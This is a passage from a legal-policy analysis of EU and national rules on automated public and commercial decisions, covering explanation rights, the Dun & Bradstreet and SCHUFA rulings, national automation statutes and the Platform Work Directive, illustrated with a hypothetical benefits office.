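| Article 86 AI Act | Decisions based on most high-risk systems listed in Annex III | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
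| Article 41 EU Charter | Decisions by EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies | A hearing, access to her file and reasons |
| Article 47 EU Charter | Violations of rights under EU law | An effective remedy before an independent court |

The Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal force as the EU treaties. Article 41, on good administration, does not bind national authorities such as the benefits office. However, the CJEU treats good administration as a general principle that national authorities must respect when they implement EU law. Much of a purely national benefit is still left to national law. An applicant can rely on Article 47 in national courts if the office denies her an explanation that the GDPR guarantees.

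Article 22(3) does not cover the benefits office directly either. The office needs a statute to automate its refusals, and that statute must itself provide equivalent safeguards.

If an official properly examines each refusal, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, and the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply either. Article 86 of the AI Act can fill this gap. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of the system, so a human decision can qualify. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc before the AI Act's adoption questioned what the new right would add if the GDPR already contained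 one, but concluded that it could still be useful. The main addition is that it covers decisions in which a person took part. Article 86 grants only an explanation, so an applicant who wants a review still needs to rely on another law.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Since the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the high-risk rules for Annex III begin only in December 2027, it is doubtful whether applicants can use it before then.

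### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading case on explanations began with a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. The national data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency challenged the order, citing a trade secret. The agency had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting", and this information even suggested that her credit was very good.

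In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had breached the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, refused, saying the agency had explained enough, although the agency had added nothing since the judgment. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the information.

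In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The court derived this right from the right to contest the decision, which people cannot fully use if they don't understand the reasons for it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the company cannot omit it because the system is complicated.

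Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every computing step passes this test. A formula with 34 coefficients may be complete, but few applicants could use it to find an error in their own case. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. They also held that the agency had to explain any difference between its actual profiling and the result it had given her.

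Under the ruling, a company can still invoke a trade secret, but it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The company, which has an interest in secrecy, no longer makes the decision, but the review may add another dispute to a case that had already lasted years.

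It also allows a judge to see material that the person cannot answer. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) criticises a similar arrangement in Hungarian immigration cases, in which courts can read classified documents but the foreigners concerned do not learn why the authorities consider them a threat. Matevžič argues that a judge's access does not enable people to challenge the allegations. National security is usually a stronger reason for secrecy than a company's commercial interests, so a credit agency should find it even harder to justify withholding the essential reasons for a refusal.

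### Later rulings in Germany

German courts initially drew different conclusions. In April 2025, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, held that a company need not explain its scoring logic if there was no Article 22 decision and could keep its algorithm secret. Twenty-five days later, the regional court in Bayreuth required an explanation of which data affected a score, how, and with what weight (LG Bayreuth, 2025). It rejected the trade-secret defence and accepted that people could claim compensation for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes. In November, the Wiesbaden administrative court, which had sent the SCHUFA case to the CJEU, found that SCHUFA owed a consumer an individual explanation of a score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

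Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on four claims against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the claimants already had tables showing their scores, the types of data used and the default risk attached to each type. They wanted to know how the scoring method worked. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases returned to the Dresden court for a new hearing.

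The written reasons were much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must rewrite two requests that were too vague.

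Under this approach, consumers need to show that a score was decisive before they can learn how it worked, which is difficult because the bank knows far more than they do about how the score was used. The Bundesgerichtshof recognised part of the problem and criticised six higher regional courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. Applicants to the benefits office face a similar obstacle if the office says that its officials made the decision. The Amsterdam court's approach in the Uber case would help them, because the court expected the company to prove what its employees had done.

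### Two refusal notices

The applicant with the bonus could receive either of these notices:

| | Inadequate notice | Adequate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "Your risk score is 0.83. Our limit is 0.70." | "We refused your application because your monthly income is above the limit of 1,800 euros." |
| Data | "We used income and household data." | "We counted the 2,300 euros on your March payslip as your regular monthly income." |
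| Reasoning | A formula with 34 coefficients | "The system compares your regular income with the limit for your household. Your age and address made no difference." |
| What would change the result | "We cannot disclose this for reasons of business confidentiality." | "With a regular income of 1,800 euros or less, you would have met the income condition." |
| Role of the system | "We use modern technology." | "A computer system proposed this refusal. An official checked your payslip and could have changed the result." |
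| Next step | A link to an online form | "If a figure is wrong, call, write or visit us within six weeks. An official who has not handled your file will review it. If you still disagree, you can go to court." |

The adequate notice lets her see at once that the office counted her bonus as salary. Its first four rows follow the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. The row on the system's role reflects Article 86, and the last helps her prepare for a review and a court case. The ruling concerned an explanation a person had requested, so an office that puts this information in every refusal letter goes further. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends doing so for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It also recommends that any refusal to explain include reasons and arrive within a short deadline.

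BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight or poor data, so that they can complain to a supervisory authority. That is difficult to achieve in a letter, because an applicant can check her income figure but cannot tell whether the provider validated its software properly. An authority with access to the technical documents is better placed to investigate that.

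Statements about what would have changed the result also have limits, because in a system with dozens of factors, many different changes might have led to an approval, and the office can choose to mention only the least embarrassing one. The Dutch tax administration could have told parents that a shorter distance to the nursery would have lowered their risk score, without mentioning that Dutch nationality would have too. The explanation should therefore include every factor that made a substantial difference, especially any that could be discriminatory.

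An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany showed mathematically that the most popular explanation methods cannot establish whether a decision was wrong. In the example, such a method could correctly identify an income of 2,300 euros as the reason for the refusal, but it could not establish that 600 euros of this was a one-off bonus. The explanation must include the figure and its source so that the applicant can compare them with what she knows.

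### The European Law Institute's principles

*Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) sets out non-binding principles published by the European Law Institute, an independent organisation that develops proposals for better European law. It addresses them to the "operator", roughly the deployer in the AI Act.

Principle 8 calls for "an alternative human-based route" for exercising rights. This route would help an insurance customer report a change that lowers her risk when the insurer's app offers only a fixed list of changes that doesn't include hers. It would also help an artist whose platform automatically closes her account and deletes her work, if she loses access to the complaints procedure along with the account. Where a decision could cause irreversible damage, people should be able to challenge it before it takes effect. The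 benefits office would therefore have to accept objections by phone and in person, and hear an applicant before stopping the payment that covers her rent.

Principle 10 adds human review of significant decisions. For example, if a ride-hailing platform automatically dismisses drivers who complete fewer than five rides a week, a driver whose phone failed should be able to explain this to a person who can reverse the dismissal. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell considers checking every decision unnecessary, because it would remove the benefits of automation.

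The weakness of Principle 10 is that, unless a law says otherwise, the operator chooses which decisions people can have reviewed and under what conditions. A benefits office could limit reviews to applicants who submit new documents within three days. A legislator who adopted the principle would need to set the deadline and list the decisions people can have reviewed, including every refusal of an essential benefit.

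### People who never object

Critics of relying on individual rights point out that few people complain. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 100 applicants. Sixty understand from the letter what went wrong, and 30 of them object. Reviewers correct 20 of these refusals, and two more applicants win in court. The other 78 get nothing. Even if the reviewers had caught every error, they would have helped only the 30 who objected.

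These figures are invented, but they show why improving the review alone achieves so little. The applicants who drop out are also unlikely to be a random group, since people who read poorly or fear the authorities may give up at the first letter. Because some applicants drop out, the office cannot treat a small number of objections as evidence that its decisions are good.

Automatic review would reach people who do not complain. An official could phone every applicant before a refusal took effect and ask, "We counted 2,300 euros as your monthly income. Is that right?" At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls would take 333 hours a month, the work of two to three officials. Calling only the 200 applicants with the most to lose would take 33 hours. Some people will not answer or will need an interpreter, but the call does not depend on their knowing their rights. Having a second official reread the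 file instead would take longer, at twenty minutes per case, and still may not reveal the bonus.

### Errors that affect many people

Handling objections individually can also hide a fault in the system. If the bonus error caused 40 of the 100 wrongful refusals and only 12 of those 40 applicants objected, correcting their files would leave the other 28 without their benefit. The office should therefore record the cause of each error it corrects and, once a cause recurs, search its logs for every refusal with the same cause and reopen those files.

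Discrimination is even harder for one person to prove. An applicant with a foreign name may have been wrongly refused by chance, and a pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell gives the example of a tax authority whose system allegedly overstates the risk of tax evasion by foreigners. When a group takes legal action, the authority must be able to trace every challenged decision and provide evidence. The European Law Institute's principles therefore also require traceability, meaning that an operator can reconstruct how the system reached a particular decision.

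EU law already allows some collective claims. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, and member states may let such organisations act without this authorisation. The Representative Actions Directive lets qualified organisations sue businesses that harm consumers' collective interests, including through breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. The directive applies more readily to banks and insurers than to a benefits office, which is probably not a "trader" when it decides on statutory entitlements. Collective cases are slow and expensive, so they suit a fault that affects thousands of people better than an unusual mistake in one file.

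### Who should carry out the review

The official who confirmed the refusal has a reason to defend it, and a colleague on her team may not want to embarrass her. The office should give the file to someone outside her team, who should work out the applicant's income before seeing the first decision or the system's proposal. A small office could exchange files with a neighbouring one. Reviewers also need authority to change the result without asking a manager whose target the change would hurt.

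As with Robodebt, careful checking cannot correct a bad rule. If the office instructs staff to count every bonus as regular income, the applicant needs a court to decide whether that instruction complies with the statute.

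## National rules on automated public decisions

National law mostly determines whether a benefits office may let a computer refuse applications, because Article 22 GDPR allows such decisions where a statute permits them and protects the applicant. Germany and Finland allow automated decisions only where nobody has to exercise judgment. French and Italian judges asked instead whether the authority can explain the result, and Dutch law excludes decisions based on profiling. Several countries changed these limits in 2025 and 2026.

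### Germany and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion if it may choose the consequence, such as whether to reclaim or waive an overpayment. It has a margin of judgment if it makes the final decision on whether a condition is met, as examiners often do on the quality of an answer.

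The section has applied since 1 January 2017 and came with a reform of tax procedure, according to Ludwigs and Velling. The permissions granted under it tend to be narrow. Two of them cover notices that mostly require arithmetic. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* covers notices about broadcasting fees and repeats the ban on discretion, and a permission in Lexmea's *Bundesreisekostengesetz* covers the reimbursement of federal officials' travel expenses.

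A German benefits office would usually fall under a different provision, section 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code, which permits automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The office must also consider important facts that the applicant has supplied and the automatic procedure would miss. If the woman with the March bonus explains it in a comment box and the system reads only the payslip total, the office breaches this duty.

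Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. The Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had objected that such decisions lacked a proper legal basis, and in 2019 a deputy ombudsman criticised the Tax Administration's automated assessments on similar grounds. Under the new rules, an authority may automate a matter if it has established in advance that nothing in it needs case-by-case judgment. If some parts do need judgment, an official may decide those and leave the rest to the computer. The rules the computer applies must be written by people, which excludes systems that derive their own rules from data.

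In Finland, applicants must be able to ask for a person to reconsider an automated decision free of charge, unless the decision gives them everything they asked for and affects nobody else. The weakness in the rules is that the authority itself decides which matters need human judgment, and an office with a backlog has an incentive to decide that few do.

### France, Italy and Spain

In 2018, French senators challenged a law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. They argued that the administration would no longer set its own rules if it used self-learning systems. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC because it allowed authorities to apply only rules and criteria defined in advance. The notice of a decision must mention the algorithm, the person affected must be able to appeal, and the authority may not decide that appeal by algorithm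 alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data.

The Council then added its own requirement that the authority control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's approval therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision. A model frozen after training passes this test, but the authority may still be unable to explain how it worked, which is the harder requirement to meet with a large neural network.

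The 2018 limit applies only when an algorithm is the "sole basis" for a decision. France's family benefits fund scores households to choose whom its inspectors will check, but an inspector still decides each case, so the limit gives these households little help. La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and other organisations challenged the scoring before the Council of State in October 2024.

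Italy's rules began with a mass recruitment of schoolteachers in 2015, when the education ministry's algorithm assigned some teachers to distant provinces although lower-ranked colleagues got posts nearer home. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted automation in principle but required the rule inside the software to be fully knowable to the people affected and to judges. Biber notes that the court described such systems as multidisciplinary, requiring legal, technical, computing and statistical skills. The court still required the authority to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it.

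Judgment 8472 of December 2019 set out three principles. People must be able to learn that an automated process exists and understand its logic (*knowability*). A human must be able to check, confirm or overturn the result (*non-exclusivity*). The authority must prevent the algorithm from discriminating. The court also found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, so Italian case law is more permissive than section 35a on this point.

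Law 132 of 2025 is stricter, though only for AI. Under its Article 14, public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for the outcome. This rules out an AI system that refuses applications alone, but not one that proposes 2,000 refusals a month for four officials to sign.

The main dispute in Spain has been about access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The transparency foundation Civio found that BOSCO turned away people who were entitled to the discount, including some widowed pensioners, and asked for the code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security. On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access.

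A Swedish court had reached a similar result over a program in the municipality of Trelleborg, which has automated decisions on social assistance since about 2016. Biber reports that neither the officials nor the company that built the program could satisfactorily explain how it produced decisions. The municipality called the code a trade secret, but the journalist Freddi Ramel went to court and established that it was a public document.

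One outsider who can read the code may find an error that affects thousands of households.

### SyRI and the Dutch algorithm register

Article 40 of the Dutch act that implements the GDPR allows an authority to automate a decision if it needs to do so for a legal duty or a public task, unless the decision is based on profiling. A Dutch office could therefore use a computer to compare an applicant's income with a limit, but not to refuse her because people like her often commit fraud.

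SyRI did not fit this scheme because it issued no refusals. It linked records from municipalities, the tax administration and benefit agencies, and reported people whose data suggested fraud so that officials could investigate them. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

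The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the state had disclosed too little for anyone to check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. This was a particular concern because authorities had used it in poor neighbourhoods. Biber highlights the court's point that citizens could neither anticipate the intrusion nor protect themselves against it. The court did not decide whether Article 22 applied, and the state did not appeal.

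Rules about discretion, such as section 35a and the Finnish chapter, would not have stopped SyRI, because officials made every final decision. The judgment applied to the system because it concerned the use of people's data, regardless of what officials later decided.

The government responded to the secrecy by opening a public algorithm register in December 2022, where public bodies describe what their systems do and which data they use. The register helps journalists and researchers find systems worth examining, but no general statute requires authorities to list their systems, so they can leave out those they would rather not discuss. Applicants also can't learn from an entry whether the system handled their file. In 2024 the government consulted on whether the General Administrative Law Act should contain rules on algorithmic decisions.

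### Is "reasonable effort to find work" a rule?

Most of these countries treat calculation as safer to automate than judgment. To test that distinction, suppose the benefits office applies a statute that grants the benefit only to people who make a "reasonable effort to find work".

Fixed rules determine parts of an unemployment benefit. Biber describes a system that draws on population and tax records and, if an applicant meets all the conditions, calculates how much the office will pay and for how long. Two officials with the same salary data should get the same answer, and if they differ, one has made a mistake.

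A program can count job applications, but deciding whether someone has made a "reasonable effort" requires a person to know what was possible for that applicant and judge how much the law can fairly expect. For example, one applicant lives in a village with few vacancies, looks after a disabled child and has sent four careful applications. Another has sent twenty copies of the same message to hospitals looking for surgeons, although he has never studied medicine. The first applicant tried harder, even though she sent fewer applications.

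The condition calls for judgment, but the German test does not clearly exclude it from automation. German lawyers distinguish a vague term from a margin of judgment. Courts normally decide for themselves what a vague term requires, and the office then has no margin in the legal sense, even though applying the term takes a lot of thought. The Finnish test gives a better answer because it is based directly on whether the matter needs individual judgment. Under that test, an official could assess the effort, and the computer could check the income and calculate the payment.

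The office could save more time by automating only acceptances. If the law treated ten genuine applications a month as enough, the computer could accept everyone who had documented ten and send the rest to an official. The computer might wrongly accept the man with the twenty messages, but an official would consider the case of the woman in the village.

### Turning discretion into code

The obvious objection to allowing automation only where a decision involves no discretion is that an authority can remove the discretion by changing the rule. If it replaces "reasonable effort" with "at least eight applications a month", the decision no longer requires judgment and a computer may make it, even though the authority understands the applicant no better than before.

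Austria has largely accepted this approach. Until now, a human had to approve every written decision there. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the National Council, the lower house, voted on 23 September to allow fully automated decisions. Cornelißen writes in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (2026) that the three governing parties voted in favour and the Freedom Party and the Greens against. The upper house still had to consent, but this was considered a formality. The government's examples of automated decisions were fee notices and general grants.

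The notes to the ministry's draft, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, give the reasoning, though the final law may differ in detail. Discretion does not in itself rule out automation, because an authority can sometimes set out in advance, by regulation or decree, how it will use its discretion. The notes rely on a 1987 ruling in which the Constitutional Court held that a valid decision need not result from any particular person's thinking. However, the authority must have a "determining influence" on the process.

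For a rule-based program, the head of the office can exercise that influence by approving the program, since its results are fixed in advance. A learning system needs more under the draft:

- The authority must be able to trace how the system works, including the data used to train it.
- It must document a test phase showing that only the legal criteria produce the results.
- The system may not, as a rule, go on changing how it reaches them.
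- If the law changes, the authority must approve and test the adapted system again.

The draft also lets applicants opt out at the start of the procedure, but they must do so in the application itself, before they know whether anything will go wrong. Anyone who receives an automated decision can object without giving reasons, after which the decision lapses and a human makes a new one. This right to object is generous, but only people who use it benefit.

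Bavaria's parliament has gone further and passed a law allowing AI to make discretionary decisions in principle in all administrative matters, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. Florian Herrmann, the minister who defended it, said the most sensible places to start were subsidies, public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits. He argued that AI bases decisions on broader knowledge and that people also make decisions that fail in court. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a blank cheque without limits or transparency, and Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits that would only shift the bureaucracy to the courts.

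Officials make mistakes, as Herrmann says, but under Austria's draft they would at least decide in advance how to use their discretion. A learning system that weighs each case itself may follow a policy that nobody chose. Herrmann also said that the law was not meant to be a comprehensive statute on the use of AI, so the safeguards will have to come from elsewhere.

In Bund und Länder's *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* of 4 December 2025, Germany's federal and state governments agreed to make AI easier to use by the end of 2027. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act is to allow automation unless a statute forbids it, which would reverse the current rule. The agreement does not specify what will happen to the section's condition about discretion. In June, the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026) announced a wider bill on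 the Act, which the government aimed to bring to cabinet in the last quarter of 2026.

The same agreement calls for legislation that suits digital processing and for trials of "Law as Code", which means drafting rules in a form that computers can execute. The objection is strongest here, because if only decisions without discretion can be automated, a government that wants to save staff has a reason to write laws that leave officials no discretion.

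Replacing a vague condition with a number has advantages. An applicant who knows that she needs eight applications can plan for it and prove that she met the target, and no official can hold her accent against her. Much depends on who sets the number. If parliament puts it in the statute, voters can see it and object. If the office merely programs eight into its software, the statute still requires a "reasonable" effort, and the woman with four careful applications should win in court. Italy's Council of State reasoned in its first 2019 judgment that software has no discretion, so the administration exercises it when it designs the program. The design is then the decision and needs the publicity and legal review that a decision would get.

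A fixed number can also produce lawful but harsh results, as the Dutch childcare law did. Suppose 300 applicants a month send fewer than eight job applications, and 60 of them were ill or had almost no vacancies to apply for. A strict rule refuses all 300. If officials spend twenty minutes on each file, the review takes 100 hours a month and gives the 60 a chance to explain. A legislator who replaces judgment with a number should therefore allow exceptions for unforeseen circumstances, much as section 31a of the German Social Code does.

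### Which rules cover simple programs

Most of the national rules cover simple programs as well as AI, but they differ on how much the software must do before they apply.

| Rule | Simple programs | Learning systems |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Covered | Covered on the same terms |
| France, decision 2018-765 DC | Covered | May not be the sole basis if they revise their own rules without approval |
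| Italy, rulings of 2019 | Covered | Covered by the same three principles |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | Not covered | May only support a human decision |
| Finland, rules of 2023 | Covered | Excluded, because people must write the rules |
| Netherlands, Article 40 | Covered; may not decide by profiling | The same |
| Austria, draft of section 18a | Covered | Allowed after tests and with traceable training data |

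Law 132 is the exception. Oddly, an Italian office may let an ordinary program refuse an application, subject to the 2019 principles, while a more accurate AI system may only advise. The difference is arguably justified because officials can read and correct an ordinary program's rules, but in practice they may not do so. BOSCO and the Trelleborg program both applied fixed rules, and in both cases outsiders had to go to court to find out what those rules were.

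## What a further framework could add to EU law

The GDPR, the AI Act and national statutes overlap, so a new framework is worth adding only where none of them protects people. Small changes to the hypothetical benefits office example show where those gaps are.

### Six gaps in the present rules

| Gap | Version of the benefits office | What current law offers | What a framework could add |
|---|---|---|---|
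| Programs that are not AI | A simple calculator refuses people because someone typed in last year's income limit | The GDPR and national law, but not the AI Act's duties on oversight and logs | Duties that depend on the effect of a decision, whatever the software |
| A person nominally involved | Officials spend two minutes on each file, and the office says that they decide | Article 22 GDPR, but only if a court finds the check inadequate | The same safeguards whether a system takes a decision or supports it |
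| Systems outside the high-risk list | Software summarises medical reports and omits a diagnosis | The GDPR; the Commission's draft guidelines would exempt the software from the high-risk rules | Review by someone who reads the full reports |
| Harm to groups | The system wrongly refuses 4% of eligible applicants with domestic payslips and 12% of those with foreign ones | Bans on discrimination, but little help for an individual who has to prove the pattern | Regular comparison of groups, with results that outsiders can see |
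| No duty to measure oversight | Officials have training and a stop button but catch five of 100 wrong proposals | A duty of effective oversight without a threshold | Tests with known errors and a minimum catch rate |
| Late start | The office installs its system in October 2027 and never changes the design | The GDPR, equality law and national law until August 2030 | Interim duties for public bodies |

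EU law leaves a gap for simple programs. Article 22 GDPR covers a calculator that refuses people on its own, but that protection ends once an official properly checks each result. If the calculator is too simple to count as AI, the AI Act's rules on oversight and explanation don't apply either. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, describe a similar gap in ordinary workplaces, where managers use tools that fall outside the Act's definition of AI. They add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets.

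The limits of the high-risk list may matter more to bank customers than to benefit claimants. The list includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore use a model's fraud alert to freeze an account without meeting the high-risk duties, even though a frozen account can stop a family from paying its rent.

Between October 2027 and the end of July 2030, the office would handle 68,000 proposed refusals before the high-risk duties applied to its system. If 5% were wrong, there would be 3,400 wrong proposals. A new EU regulation would come too late for the applicants affected. The AI Act's rules for such systems will apply six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them. At that pace, a regulation proposed in January 2027 would apply from September 2033.

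The most serious gap is the lack of a duty to measure human oversight, because without measurements an authority can hardly prove a breach of the existing oversight duties.

### What member states may still do

A member state could close some of these gaps itself, but EU law limits how. Where the EU has fully regulated a matter, member states may not add stricter rules (*pre-emption*). According to the AI Act's preamble, states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

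Suppose a member state required every company selling software that proposes refusals to design it so that officials see the evidence before the proposal. The AI Act already regulates how providers design high-risk systems for human oversight. A company could therefore argue that a system that complies with the Act can be sold in every member state without a special screen for one of them, and it would probably win.

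Lawyers disagree about how much further pre-emption goes. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that it could displace national rules even for AI systems on which it imposes hardly any duties. On this reading, the EU chose to leave most systems almost unregulated, and a state that regulates them undoes that choice. Article 2(11) gives this reading some support because it expressly allows states to protect workers better when employers use AI, which suggests states may lack the same freedom for benefit claimants.

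On a narrower reading, the Act displaces national rules only on matters it regulates. Article 26 leaves deployers' other duties under national law intact. The preamble adds that a system's high-risk status does not make its use lawful under other laws. If a state may forbid a use altogether, it can presumably also allow that use on conditions. However, the preamble protects only national laws that are compatible with EU law, so it does not settle which ones are.

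For decisions by public authorities, the narrower reading is more convincing. The AI Act is mainly single-market law, and a state that requires its own benefits office to hear applicants does little to obstruct trade in software. The EU also has no general power to write procedural law for national offices. The narrower reading is less convincing for a national rule on recruitment software, because companies sell that software across borders.

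Careful drafting can reduce the risk of a challenge. A rule that no office may refuse a benefit before an official has heard the applicant regulates the decision, and it applies equally whether the office uses a neural network, a calculator or a paper form. Germany's section 35a works this way. Italy's Law 132 singles out AI, so it is more open to challenge.

A further framework would have a more secure legal basis in the GDPR, because the AI Act leaves it intact. A statute that authorises automatic refusals under Article 22 could permit them only for offices that regularly test their systems and publish the results. The GDPR also lets states set more specific rules for processing data in public tasks, and these could cover decisions in which an official takes part.

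The exception for workers may help applicants indirectly. The officials at the benefits office are workers, and their employer uses AI to organise their work. A national law that limited them to reviewing three proposed refusals an hour would protect them from excessive pressure and give applicants a more careful check. A court might still ask whether the law really concerned working conditions, so the legislator would need evidence that high caseloads harm the staff.

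### The Platform Work Directive as a model

EU law already contains a fuller set of duties to protect one group, people who find work through apps such as Uber. These duties are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Its rules on automated decisions apply to the self-employed as well as to employees.

The Directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect these people, including decisions on pay, working time and access to jobs. It therefore applies whether or not the software counts as AI, appears on a high-risk list or has a person working alongside it. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close someone's account on a platform.

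Platforms must employ enough people to oversee such decisions. Overseers need the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including whether it treats them equally, and it must involve their representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

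The platform must give a driver written reasons for closing an account no later than the day the closure takes effect. The driver can discuss the facts with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the closure infringed the driver's rights, the platform must reverse it or, if that is impossible, compensate the driver. The drivers whose accounts Uber closed without speaking to them had to go to an appeal court to establish much more limited rights.

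A wider framework should not copy the Directive's weaknesses, one of which is its conflicting deadlines. Suppose a platform closes a driver's account on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to answer, but read literally, the Directive requires it to correct an unlawful closure by 15 March, two weeks after the original decision. National laws should make clear which date counts.

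The requirement that a human make the decision also does not specify how carefully they must make it. The duties on training and authority help, but the evaluation every two years measures the effects of decisions, not how many errors the overseers catch. Two years is also a long interval, during which the benefits office would handle 48,000 proposed refusals.

Another problem with applying the model to benefits is that many platform workers can turn to a union, while claimants often have no organisation with similar rights. A legislator would have to choose an organisation, such as a welfare advice charity, and fund its expertise. For platform workers, the Directive requires platforms with more than 250 workers in a country to pay for an expert to assist the workers' representatives, provided the cost is proportionate.

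Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the Directive. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that in Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states was still asking the government for a draft bill shortly before the deadline. Trade unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

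On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can take late states to court, but that does not help a driver in the meantime. Once a deadline has passed, people can rely on a directive's clear and unconditional rules against the state, but not against a private company. A driver in a country that has not transposed the directive therefore cannot sue Uber directly under the rule that a human must decide. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

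### Algorithmic management in other workplaces

The Directive does not protect a warehouse employee when similar software sets their shifts and targets. In March 2025, a Commission study found that existing EU law addressed only some of the risks to workers, according to Inside Privacy's *Algorithmic Management*. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management (automated systems that direct, monitor or assess workers).

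On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a proposal on algorithmic management, according to the Parliament's summary, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Despite the large majority, members disagreed about binding rules. The employment committee had asked for a "legislative proposal", but the centre-right European People's Party got the word "legislative" removed, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’* reports. The Commission also appears deadlocked over whether to include binding rules in its planned Quality Jobs Act, according to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (2025).

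The German digital industry association Bitkom urged members of the Parliament to reject the committee's report. The European Trade Union Confederation wanted binding legislation, citing automated dismissals and invasive surveillance, according to industriAll Europe. In its formal answer of 10 March 2026, the Commission avoided committing to legislate (Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*).

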